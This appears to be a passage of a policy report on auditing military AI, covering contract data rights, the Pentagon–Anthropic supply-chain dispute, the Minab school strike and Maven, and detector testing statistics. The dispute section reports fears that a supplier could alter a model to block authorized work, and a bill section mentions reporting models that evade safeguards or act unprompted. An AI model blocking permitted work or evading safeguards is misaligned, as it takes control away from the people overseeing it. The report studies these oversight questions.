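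Civilian examples in the report show how missing contract terms can limit an agency. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used a model to assess storm damage from aerial images, but it could not share the outputs with other federal and state partners because it had not obtained certain data rights when it awarded the contract. FEMA saved time on another AI tool by using an existing contract, but then found that it could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. A military program office that made either mistake would have trouble helping an auditor, even if it wanted to.

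A contract should give the government, and any oversight body it names, the right to run the delivered version on data that the supplier has not seen. This right should continue after each update, and the supplier should have no veto over who reads the results. Under April 2025 guidance from the White House budget office, vendors should not have access to the data used for independent evaluations, and these data should resemble the data the system will process in use. The guidance exempts systems such as Maven, but the department is free to copy its terms. Maven officials told GAO that they had given several vendors small contracts to test their products before making larger purchases.

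The government's data rights should cover the images, alerts, logs and analysts' corrections, and should let it keep them after the contract ends and pass them to GAO or an inspector general. Maven officials held a two-day meeting on data rights with legal, program and contracting staff but said afterward that they still needed more training on the clauses. GAO reports that Maven's later contracts have more specific terms on data ownership.

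Notice of model changes matters most when the government buys AI as a service, as it did in most of the contracts GAO assessed. The vendor may then replace the model without delivering anything that a contracting officer would notice. A useful clause would require a version number, advance notice of each update and a description of what changed. It would also let the government delay updates until it had tested them, and require someone to keep the old versions. Otherwise, the model that produced an alert in March may no longer exist when an auditor asks about it in November.

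The Pentagon often buys AI through "other transaction agreements", which are exempt from most federal procurement rules. Congress allows them for research, prototypes and some later production. In July 2025, the department used them for deals worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. These agreements can attract companies that dislike government contracting, but they do not always include the usual oversight clauses, so officials have to decide which protections to add. An auditor needs to read the agreement before assuming that it gives any right to inspect.

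Standard contract clauses on testing, performance monitoring and data rights would help. The department's 2022 Responsible AI plan called for a toolkit containing such clauses, but as of September 2025 the department was reportedly still developing it.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

A supplier can also restrict what the armed forces do with its model. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude in March 2025 under a government-specific usage policy. In September 2025, the Pentagon insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the company's court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

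On February 27, 2026, Hegseth publicly directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that this label allows the government to exclude a company from defense contracts over risks such as spying or sabotage. The department canceled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from subcontracting to the company. It also required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months, and Anthropic argued that this was inconsistent with calling it a risk. The Yale Journal on Regulation noted that the department had used a rarely invoked law when it could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

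People who consider a supplier's limits a useful check can point out that the limits apply before a model is used, whereas an audit office usually reviews its use afterward. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the court the designation exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting the company.

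Critics object that Anthropic is unelected. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials accountable to the President and the public. It says a vendor that can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. A company can also change its terms for commercial reasons, and it has no general duty to tell Congress how it enforces them.

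The courts have split, partly because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's First Amendment rights and struck down one designation. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record justifying its actions "slim".

On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what the company does, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It found that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the department considered authorized. Under this ruling, the Pentagon can bar Claude from defense work, but the rest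 of the government may still use it.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

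Other suppliers have accepted broader terms. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use".

A supplier's limits on use are a weak substitute for public oversight, because they may change in the next contract and outsiders usually cannot see whether anyone follows them. But the critics object to private control over how the military uses a model, and their argument does not count against clauses that let public auditors test the model or learn when it changes. The majority's worry that a supplier might alter its model is a good reason for those clauses, because a commander who wants to know whether an update has disabled a function needs much the same version record and test results as an auditor.

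### Following up on findings

GAO makes recommendations to the Defense Department and publishes what the department has done about them, but it can't order changes. GAO made seven recommendations in its March 2022 report on the department's AI strategies and inventory, and the department agreed with all of them. GAO has since closed six as implemented. The seventh was to issue guidance on who is responsible for what when parts of the department collaborate on AI. In August 2026, officials were still working on that guidance and expected to finish by April 2027.

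GAO can close a recommendation before the underlying problem is solved. It asked for a plan for preparing the AI inventory and closed that recommendation when the department produced a high-level roadmap. Closing it did not require a complete inventory, which the department still lacked in 2026. GAO also asked for a plan to bring users onto a shared AI development platform, and marked that recommendation as implemented although the department had since dropped the platform and adopted alternatives. Legislators should therefore read GAO's explanation as well as the status.

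Similarly, the Maven team satisfied the first of the inspector general's two recommendations, to document its monitoring procedures, but the second was still open when MeriTalk reported on the evaluation. A senior acquisition official had agreed to that second recommendation, which called for a review of whether other programs should adopt Maven's methods. The inspector general had warned that later AI programs might not benefit from Maven's lessons, and GAO's April 2026 finding on uncollected lessons supports that warning.

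Congress has more leverage when it attaches conditions to funding. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 withheld a quarter of the travel budget of the defense secretary's office until he gave the armed services committees unedited video of strikes on suspected drug boats. Congress could do the same for AI, for instance by withholding part of Maven's budget until the department gives GAO the test results for each version in use.

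Section 1533 of the same act requires the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models and develop a department-wide framework for evaluating them. The team could produce documents that auditors can request, but it works inside the department, and its assessments do not replace independent testing. The previous year's act requires annual reports to Congress through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. That requirement does not cover most decision-support systems.

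In September 2026, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the senior Democrats on the Senate's intelligence committee, armed services committee and defense appropriations subcommittee, asked for investigations of two reported AI failures. One was in a strike in Iran and the other in a called-off interdiction. The senators wanted Hegseth and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to give inspectors general unrestricted access. They also asked whether there had been other significant failures the public did not know about, and called for greater disclosure of the findings. Gulf News' *Senators demand full access for watchdogs to review AI use* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish that the failures occurred.

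The letter did not oblige Hegseth to do anything. Both incidents probably involve operational plans or intelligence, so he could use section 408 to stop the Pentagon's inspector general from examining them. In effect, the senators were asking him not to use that power. As members of the minority, they could not issue subpoenas on their own. In Germany, a quarter of the Bundestag's defense committee can force an inquiry. The senators could still go to GAO, which accepts requests from senior minority members. One of the two senators who requested GAO's 2026 review of AI purchases was the ranking Democrat on his committee.

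In the weeks after the letter, GAO published its October review, which it had begun long before, and two other senators proposed new duties for suppliers. The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, sponsored by Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, would give the defense secretary 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

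Those companies would have to tell the department who has access to their models' weights and training, how they secure the models, and whether the models have evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that this information was still accurate. They would have to report security incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours of discovery. They would have to report serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behavior within seven days of finding that the problem was material.

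If the bill passes, GAO could request these reports from the department as agency records, which would be easier than getting them from the companies. But the bill is mainly about security, so a supplier could comply even if its detector kept misclassifying fuel trucks as launchers. A small company that supplied only the detector might also fall below the $100 million threshold.

### What an oversight body can publish

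GAO must keep an agency's records as confidential as the agency does, but section 716 does not let anyone withhold information from Congress on that basis. GAO can therefore give Congress a full report and publish a shorter one. In February 2022, it gave Congress a sensitive report on AI strategies, and in March it released a public version that left out what the department deemed sensitive. The department therefore influenced what the public could read about its own shortcomings. Congress also puts budget details and instructions in classified annexes to its bills and reports, which members can read but the public cannot.

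A redacted report can still be useful. An enemy might learn something from a detector's error rate against each type of camouflage, but would learn much less from a statement that the detector missed its required accuracy and the department fielded it anyway. Auditors can also publish what kinds of evidence they examined and which requests the department refused. This helps readers judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion, since different claims require very different levels of access.

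| Claim | Access the auditor needs | What the auditor can say without it |
|---|---|---|
| A policy exists | The signed text and its date, plus clearance if it is classified | Officials say they have a policy |
| A test was run | The test plan, dated results and the version number of the system tested | Officials say they tested the system |
| A test result is sound | A working copy of that version, the scoring method and test data that the supplier has not seen | The reported method is reasonable and the calculations are correct |
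| A particular output was justified | The original inputs, model version, threshold and analyst's entries, plus the other intelligence available at the time | The system is usually right, or usually wrong, in similar cases |

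## Tracing the data behind an output

An auditor has to trace an output back through the data that produced it to judge whether the output was justified. Data lineage is the recorded path of a piece of data from its source to the output that used it. Without this record, an auditor cannot tell whether the software misread a recent image or correctly read a ten-year-old one.

Suppose a targeting platform lists a building as a "vehicle depot". To trace that label, an auditor starts with the source, such as a satellite image, and the date it was taken. The auditor then needs to know which person or model applied the label, when, and on what evidence. A label from an analyst who compared several images deserves more trust than one copied from an older list.

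After that, software usually transforms the data several times. It might crop the image, convert its coordinates to another format or merge two records that seem to describe the same building. Any of these steps can introduce an error. Merging records can also drop a field that nobody thought was important, such as the date of the image.

The record ends up in the force's authoritative database, which planners go by when two records disagree. The targeting platform makes its own copy of this database, and the analyst sees only the copy. If the platform copies the database every Sunday, a correction made on Monday will not appear for six days. The auditor therefore needs the copy the analyst saw when approving the target, because the database may have changed by the time of the audit.

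The data behind the pump forecasts follows a similar path. It starts with a pressure reading or a mechanic's entry in a maintenance log, and the label is the fault code the mechanic picks. If a mechanic in a hurry picks the first code on the menu, the model will learn from that code as if it were correct.

### Training data and live data

A model learns from training data before it is used. In operation, the system reads live data, such as current images, the target database and the list of protected sites. If the people who labelled the training images marked many fuel trucks as launchers, the detector will probably make the same mistake. A test on correctly labelled images should reveal the problem, and the supplier can then correct the training labels and retrain the model.

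An error in live data may affect only one output. If the database lists a clinic as a depot, even an accurate model can put the clinic on a target list. The supplier's tests won't reveal the error because they didn't include that record. Someone has to find and correct the record, since retraining the model won't fix it.

The supplier often holds the training data, while the armed forces and intelligence agencies hold most of the live data. American auditors may therefore be able to check the target database even when a company refuses to show them how it trained the model.

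Live data can later become training data. If the supplier retrains a detector on the alerts that analysts accepted, a clinic they wrongly accepted as a depot becomes a training example of a depot. An auditor should ask whether anyone removes such examples after a correction.

### Checking a sample of outputs

The auditor starts by choosing a sample of outputs, without letting the unit pick them. If 5 percent of the records behind a target list are out of date, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If only 1 percent are out of date, the chance falls to about 45 percent. The auditor therefore has good reason to add some records where an error would do the most harm, such as old entries for buildings near homes.

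For each output, the auditor asks for every step back to the source and records the age of each input. The age should run from when someone last observed the object, which may be much earlier than when someone last edited the record. The acceptable age depends on the object. The position of a mobile launcher may be useless after an hour, while a runway stays in place for decades. Buildings are harder to judge because their use can change completely while the walls stay the same.

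The auditor should next look for records that contradict the output, including in systems not connected to the authoritative database. The US Defense Intelligence Agency maintains a database of potential targets and assigns each one an identifier, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*. A note in another system may lack that identifier, so the auditor should also search by location. Public maps, commercial satellite images and websites are also worth checking.

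Finally, the auditor tests whether a correction reaches the targeting platform. On a test copy of the systems, an analyst enters a harmless change wherever analysts normally record what they see. The auditor then measures how long the change takes to appear in the authoritative database and on the platform, and checks whether it reaches lists that people exported earlier.

The following hypothetical case shows how a correction from 2019 can fail to reach an output in 2026.

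| Date | Event | Date on the target record |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | A satellite photographs a building, and an analyst enters it in the target database as a vehicle depot | May 2014 |
| August 2019 | Another analyst sees a new fence and market stalls, and notes the change in an imagery tool that has no link to the database | May 2014 |
| March 2023 | Technicians move all records to a new database, which replaces the date on each with the date of the move | March 2023 |
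| February 2026 | The targeting platform copies the record and lists the building as a vehicle depot | March 2023 |

If the unit's rule is to review any record more than five years old, the rule doesn't cover this one, because it appears to be less than three years old. An auditor who traces the record back to the image finds that the evidence is almost 12 years old. The age of the evidence is a good reason to look again, but it doesn't show that the building has changed. A search of the imagery tool by location would find the 2019 note and reveal the market.

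The correction test could have caught the fault much earlier. In late 2019, an auditor could have entered a dummy note in the imagery tool, waited a week and found that it never reached the target database. This would have exposed the missing link for every building at once, before any of them was on a strike list.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, on land that had once been part of the base.

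Satellite images show that the building and the base shared one compound in 2013, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. A Bloomberg investigation published in September, which the Los Angeles Times carried as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), describes a 2018 image with brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* describes an image from December 2025 in which dozens of children are playing in the schoolyard. The school also had an official website, and Reuters (2026) cites archived copies of it.

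Public evidence also points strongly to an American missile. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile in the area. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments as coming from a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. The fragments are weaker evidence than the video because CNN, in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, could not confirm that those in published photographs came from the school rather than the base.

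The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame, then said in July that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), which conducted the attack, told Congress that the school was on an active IRGC missile base, according to Yeniçağ's *ABD'nin İran'daki okul katliamında istihbarat raporları görmezden gelinmiş*. That claim is hard to reconcile with the fence and separate entrance.

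The death toll varies by source. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, reports that in April Minab's prosecutor gave a final figure of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Amnesty International also counts 156 dead, including 120 children. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

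Iranian state media reported a higher toll of 168 children and 14 teachers. But *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for a total of at least 168 dead, so some reports may have confused the total with the number of children. Human Rights Watch (2026) matched some names on lists of the dead with details on body bags and caskets, which supports part of the list but does not settle the total. In March, the US government had not confirmed any figure, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*.

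### What officials say about the cause

Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from unnamed officials. In March, Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside CENTCOM, but the Pentagon has not released the results. The claims that follow may be accurate, but nobody outside the government can yet compare them with those results.

One early question was whether the missile had gone astray. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that several people familiar with the strike told the Washington Post the school building was on an American target list. If so, the missile hit its intended target, and the error was in the data about that target.

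Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which continued to list the site as an IRGC facility. Personnel then fed this uncorrected record into Maven with other potential targets, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

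The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its intended replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one, and GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Analysts reviewed the Minab building several times, but none updated the record.

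Reports about the age of the evidence are hard to reconcile. Targeting officials used satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school, according to a New York Times report described in The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. That would date the images to about 2019, seven years before the strike, but commercial images from 2018 already showed the pitch and the painted walls. The military's images may have been older than reported, or they may have shown a school that nobody recognized. CNN's sources said the record for the IRGC base was more than ten years old, but they may have meant the database entry rather than the images.

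The schedule left little time to find such errors. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. With Maven, staff spent several minutes on target list work that had taken hours in past conflicts, according to the Los Angeles Times. Analysts could not refresh every record before the attack, so they started with mobile and higher-threat sites and left fixed ones for later, according to CNN reporting cited in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026).

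Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm. These teams map the civilian surroundings of a target and suggest ways to attack it with less risk to civilians. People with direct knowledge of the cuts told Bloomberg that he reduced the teams' staff by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and that CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one. Straight Arrow News reports that CENTCOM later refilled a handful of positions.

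No member of the team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not mandatory. Officials said commanders had also decided not to involve the team in planning. It is unclear whether the team would have noticed the school. There is good evidence that the staff cuts were a missed opportunity, but the evidence does not show that they caused the strike.

Accounts also differ on whether anyone received a warning. The officials told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, although it is unclear why they expected this. CNN's sources said MIDB and MARS both marked some records as outdated, but senior commanders approved the targets anyway to save time. Two of the sources said this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

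Both accounts could be true. The warnings may have been in the databases but missing from Maven's copy of the records, or commanders may have seen warnings that the staff who relied on Maven did not. If Maven's copy lacked the warnings, engineers would have to add them. If commanders saw the warnings and overrode them, the Pentagon would need a rule on who may do that and what reasons they must record. An investigator could find out which happened by comparing the record that Maven displayed with the database entry and the log of approvals.

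### Software or human error

Palantir denies that Maven was to blame. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data behind a target or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had failed. Two people familiar with its contracts said the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data in Maven. But they also said users of such tools often come to expect things the contract does not promise.

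Since the strike, Palantir has added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work. The person said the features had already caught some anomalies. This is compatible with Palantir's denial, since its earlier contract may not have required these features. The additions suggest that software can perform at least some of the checks that CENTCOM personnel thought they already had.

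Others blame people rather than AI. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably a common human mistake in wartime. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder. The New Indian Express notes that public reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

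The investigators reportedly found that some personnel relied too much on Project Maven. That could be true even though the false record was a human failure and the site had changed before Maven existed. If planners believed that the software was checking the age of the intelligence, they had less reason to check it themselves. Relying on software in this way is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

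It is harder to say whether the strike would have happened without Maven. Planners working by hand would have had more time with each target or prepared fewer targets. But analysts had already reviewed this building several times without correcting the record, so more time alone might not have been enough.

### The unreleased report and the UN finding

The investigator gave initial findings to CENTCOM in April, according to members of Congress. Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that by early July, the military had still not ordered the standard in-depth review of the intelligence, which analysts, usually from the DIA, carry out after a notable strike. A US official said the investigation replaced this review and had to be independent of any agency with a role in the strike. This argument has some merit, because the DIA runs the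 target database and would have been examining its own records. But one of Cohen's sources said both inquiries could have gone ahead at once.

In October, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report on the Iran school strike at least until after the November 3 midterm elections, although others had described it as nearly complete for months. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that the House's draft defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completion. The 30 days would not begin while the Pentagon says the investigation is unfinished, which weakens the provision.

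Senators had taken a stronger approach in June by trying to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted the report, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). On November 22, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by The Atlantic, still listed the causes of the strike among the things the Pentagon had not disclosed.

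In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran said it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, Hindustan Times reported. The attacks were in Minab and, on the same day, in Lamerd, where a strike killed 22 people. The mission said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the Minab school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

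"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the mission's report is not binding. The Defense Department declined to comment on it. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The US government has denied the mission's claims, according to Outlook India.

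### What a check of the data could have found

Much of this evidence existed long before the war. If the officials' account is correct, an auditor who searched by location in 2024, for example, could have found the 2019 note, and commercial images would have shown the wall and the playground. A correction test could have revealed that notes in the analyst's system never reached the target database. These checks would not have required access to Maven's models or Palantir's cooperation, and they would have been easier in peacetime, before analysts had to choose which of thousands of records to refresh first.

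Random sampling might still have missed this building. The correction test is more reliable for this kind of fault, because a missing link between two systems affects every note analysts write in one of them. Some targeting experts also suggest that software should compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and send any anomalies to a person, according to The Decoder. This would produce some false alarms, since public maps contain mistakes and an enemy could label a barracks as a school. Someone should therefore recheck a mismatched target before approving it, but the software should not remove it from the list automatically.

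An explanation of the software's output would probably not have helped. A faithful explanation identifies what drove a model's output. If Maven had given one for recommending the Minab site, it might have included the database entry for an IRGC facility and the high priority that planners gave to the IRGC's navy. This could have accurately described how the software reached its recommendation and might have reassured a reviewer, but it would have repeated the false record. It also could not have mentioned the 2019 note if that note never reached Maven.

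## Testing how well threats are detected

To measure how often a detector misreads good images, testers run it on cases where they already know the right answer and count its mistakes. Tracing data can't measure this, though it can show that a target record was out of date. The test results depend heavily on which cases the testers choose, so even a correctly calculated figure can mislead an overseer about how the detector will perform in operations.

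### Four measures of a detector

Suppose a radar records 10,000 tracks a day over a border region, where each track is the path of one moving object. Ten come from hostile drones, and the rest come from birds, civilian aircraft and friendly forces. Detection software scores each track and raises an alert if the score is above a threshold.

Sensitivity is the share of real threats that the software flags. A detector with 95 percent sensitivity therefore has a miss rate of 5 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless tracks that the software flags by mistake. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct:

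precision = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alerts)

Calibration is how closely the scores match the real frequency of threats. Testers check it by grouping tracks with similar scores and counting how many in each group are hostile.

Precision and calibration depend on how common threats are. Suppose half the tracks in a test are hostile, and the scores are well calibrated on that test. In the border region, where only one track in a thousand is hostile, a track scored 0.8 would be hostile about 0.4 percent of the time instead of 80 percent, even if the software reacted to drones and birds exactly as it did in the test. Engineers can correct the scores if they know roughly how rare the threats are.

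### Why most alerts can be false

In the border example, a detector with 95 percent sensitivity finds an average of 9.5 of the ten drones each day. If its false-positive rate is 1 percent, it also flags 99.9 of the 9,990 harmless tracks. Only 9.5 of about 109 alerts are then real, a precision of about 9 percent. The table gives results for three false-positive rates, all at 95 percent sensitivity.

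| False-positive rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 | 499.5 | about 2% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 99.9 | about 9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 10.0 | about 49% |

Even at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, about half the alerts are false, because harmless tracks outnumber drones by 999 to one. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, also changes from day to day even when the software stays the same. On a day when only one drone crosses the border, precision at a 1 percent false-positive rate falls to about 1 percent.

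A precision of 9 percent may still be acceptable if analysts check the alerts, because the software has reduced 10,000 tracks to about 109 and kept nearly all the drones. A force that fired on every alert without checking would be wrong about ten times out of eleven. But if each check takes 20 minutes, the alerts require about 36 hours of work a day.

An overseer can learn little from the claim that a detector is "95 percent accurate", because the figure could be its sensitivity, its precision or the share of all tracks it classified correctly. The last measure is especially misleading when threats are rare. If one track in 1,000 were a drone, software that never raised an alert would classify 99.9 percent of tracks correctly while missing every drone.

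A test set can also overstate a detector's precision if drones are more common in it than at the border. With 500 drones and 500 harmless tracks, the detector with the 1 percent false-positive rate would raise 475 true alerts and five false ones. The supplier could truthfully report 99 percent precision, even though the same software achieves 9 percent at the border.

Something similar may have happened with license-plate cameras in Roseville, California. Police analyzed 1,427 alerts about stolen cars and possible felonies that Flock Safety's cameras had sent in 2023 and 2024. The software had misread the plate in 71 percent of them, according to Davis Vanguard's *Roseville Police Find Flock Cameras Misread 71% of License Plate Alerts* (2026). Flock responded that its cameras correctly read more than 96 percent of characters in optimal conditions. It also pointed to Roseville's older hardware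 and cameras the city had mounted higher and farther from the road than Flock recommends.

Both figures could be right. If a camera reads each character correctly 96 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will read a whole seven-character plate correctly about 75 percent of the time. Few passing cars are stolen, so even the small share of misreadings that match a stolen car's plate could outnumber the correct matches. Roseville requires officers to verify an alert before acting on it, and the department said it knew of no wrongful stops.

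### How many trials a test needs

A detector can pass a small test by luck. If its true miss rate is 1 percent, its chance of finding all *n* threats in a test is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5 percent at 299 threats. Testers therefore need about 299 independent trials without a miss to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the miss rate is below 1 percent. If they want to allow one miss, they need 473 trials.

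Only trials with a real threat count toward the miss rate. If a supplier advertises a test on 10,000 images but only 30 show a launcher, the miss rate is based on 30 trials. Even if the detector finds all 30, its true miss rate could be nearly 10 percent. A detector that finds 19 of 20 launchers has a measured sensitivity of 95 percent, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 75 percent to almost 100 percent.

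The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which they often aren't. If testers photograph ten launchers 30 times each on the same afternoon, a detector that recognizes a launcher in one picture will probably recognize it in the other 29. In the extreme case, where the result is the same in every picture of a given launcher, the 300 images amount to only ten trials. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 26 percent.

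Detection software also repeats errors on similar images. In Roseville, Flock's software flagged one man's car at least six times because it misread a 9 on his plate as an 8. Frames from a drone video resemble one another even more closely than separate images of the same plate. An auditor should therefore ask how many different vehicles, places and days a test covers, as well as how many images.

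### Why results may not carry over to operations

Even 299 independent trials measure a detector's performance only under the conditions in which they took place. A detector's operating conditions are the sensors, places, weather, targets and adversary behavior that its tests covered. Bad weather can cause errors, and so can a new camera with different resolution or contrast. Civilian trucks in another region may look more like launchers than the trucks in the test did.

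An adversary's camouflage raises the miss rate, and its decoys raise the number of false alerts. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes autonomous drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine. The drones were prone to errors, and relatively basic electronic jamming easily defeated them.

Once a detector is in use, the force may never learn whether a dismissed alert was real, and it is even less likely to learn of a launcher the software did not flag. If a unit follows up only the highest-scoring alerts and counts only those, the detector's precision will look better than it is.

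Acting on a warning can also change the outcome. *Raven Sentry*, an article from the US Army War College, describes an algorithm for predicting the locations of future attacks in Afghanistan. If such a tool warns of an attack on a town and commanders send more patrols, the absence of an attack could mean that the warning was false or that the patrols deterred the attackers. Evaluators who only count attacks would mistake a warning that prevented one for a false alarm.

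### Better tests and monitoring

Testers can start by reporting results separately for each condition. Suppose a detector finds 95 percent of launchers in 900 desert images and 30 percent in 100 snow images. Its combined sensitivity is 88.5 percent, which does not describe its performance in either place. A commander in the Arctic needs the 30 percent figure. Each condition also needs its own large sample. Claiming a miss rate below 1 percent in both desert and snow would require about 299 trials without a miss in each.

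Testers should also hold out whole regions, testing the detector on images from a region that the supplier never had. If a supplier divides its images at random between training and testing, pictures of the same base may end up in both sets, and the detector may recognize the place instead of the launcher. Results from a held-out region will usually be worse, but they better predict how the detector will perform in the next war.

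In adversarial testing, a team tries to fool the detector with concealment and decoys that an enemy could realistically use. The team should record missed targets as well as false alerts, since a detector that ignores every decoy may also ignore real launchers. A cleared overseer can check that the team was independent of the supplier and had enough time.

Someone has to keep measuring a detector's performance after it is fielded, but KJZZ reported that three of the ten officials in GAO's survey did not know whether anyone would. A unit can track how many alerts it receives, what share its analysts reject and how the scores are distributed in each region. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the detector has become worse, because the enemy may have moved more launchers into the area.

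Misses are much harder to monitor. In the border example, the software misses an average of one drone every two days, among the almost 10,000 tracks it does not flag each day. If reviewers checked a random 200 of those tracks every day, they would find a missed drone about once every 100 days. They would probably find more by choosing tracks that scored just below the threshold. They could also fly their own drones through the area without telling the analysts and count how many the software flags.

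Before fielding the detector, the program office should set the level of measured performance below which it will restrict or withdraw the software, and name the official who will make that decision. Otherwise, a unit that has come to depend on the detector may explain away each month of poor results.

Testers should also retest the model after every update, because a change that helps the detector in snow could make it worse in the desert. They can run the old and new versions on the same images and look for objects that only the old version got right. They should withhold some of these images from the supplier, which could otherwise tune the model to the test. Once testers have a good set of labelled images, this comparison may take hours or days, but they may have to wait for the right season to run a field trial in winter conditions.

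The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models, within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements not set by law, according to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. The article supports removing many of the old barriers but argues that a single test before fielding is obsolete because models keep changing. Thirty days is probably enough to rerun an existing set of test images, but it would rarely be enough to test a new use in several climates against a capable adversary.

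The department wants faster ways to test. In March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, was seeking a system to assess new models as companies released them. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) describes a planned test "harness" that would simulate degraded networks, run automated attacks on the models and examine how well people perform with them. The unit said the harness must not favor any supplier. The requirements are sensible, but a request for proposals does not show that a working harness exists.

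### Public evidence on Maven

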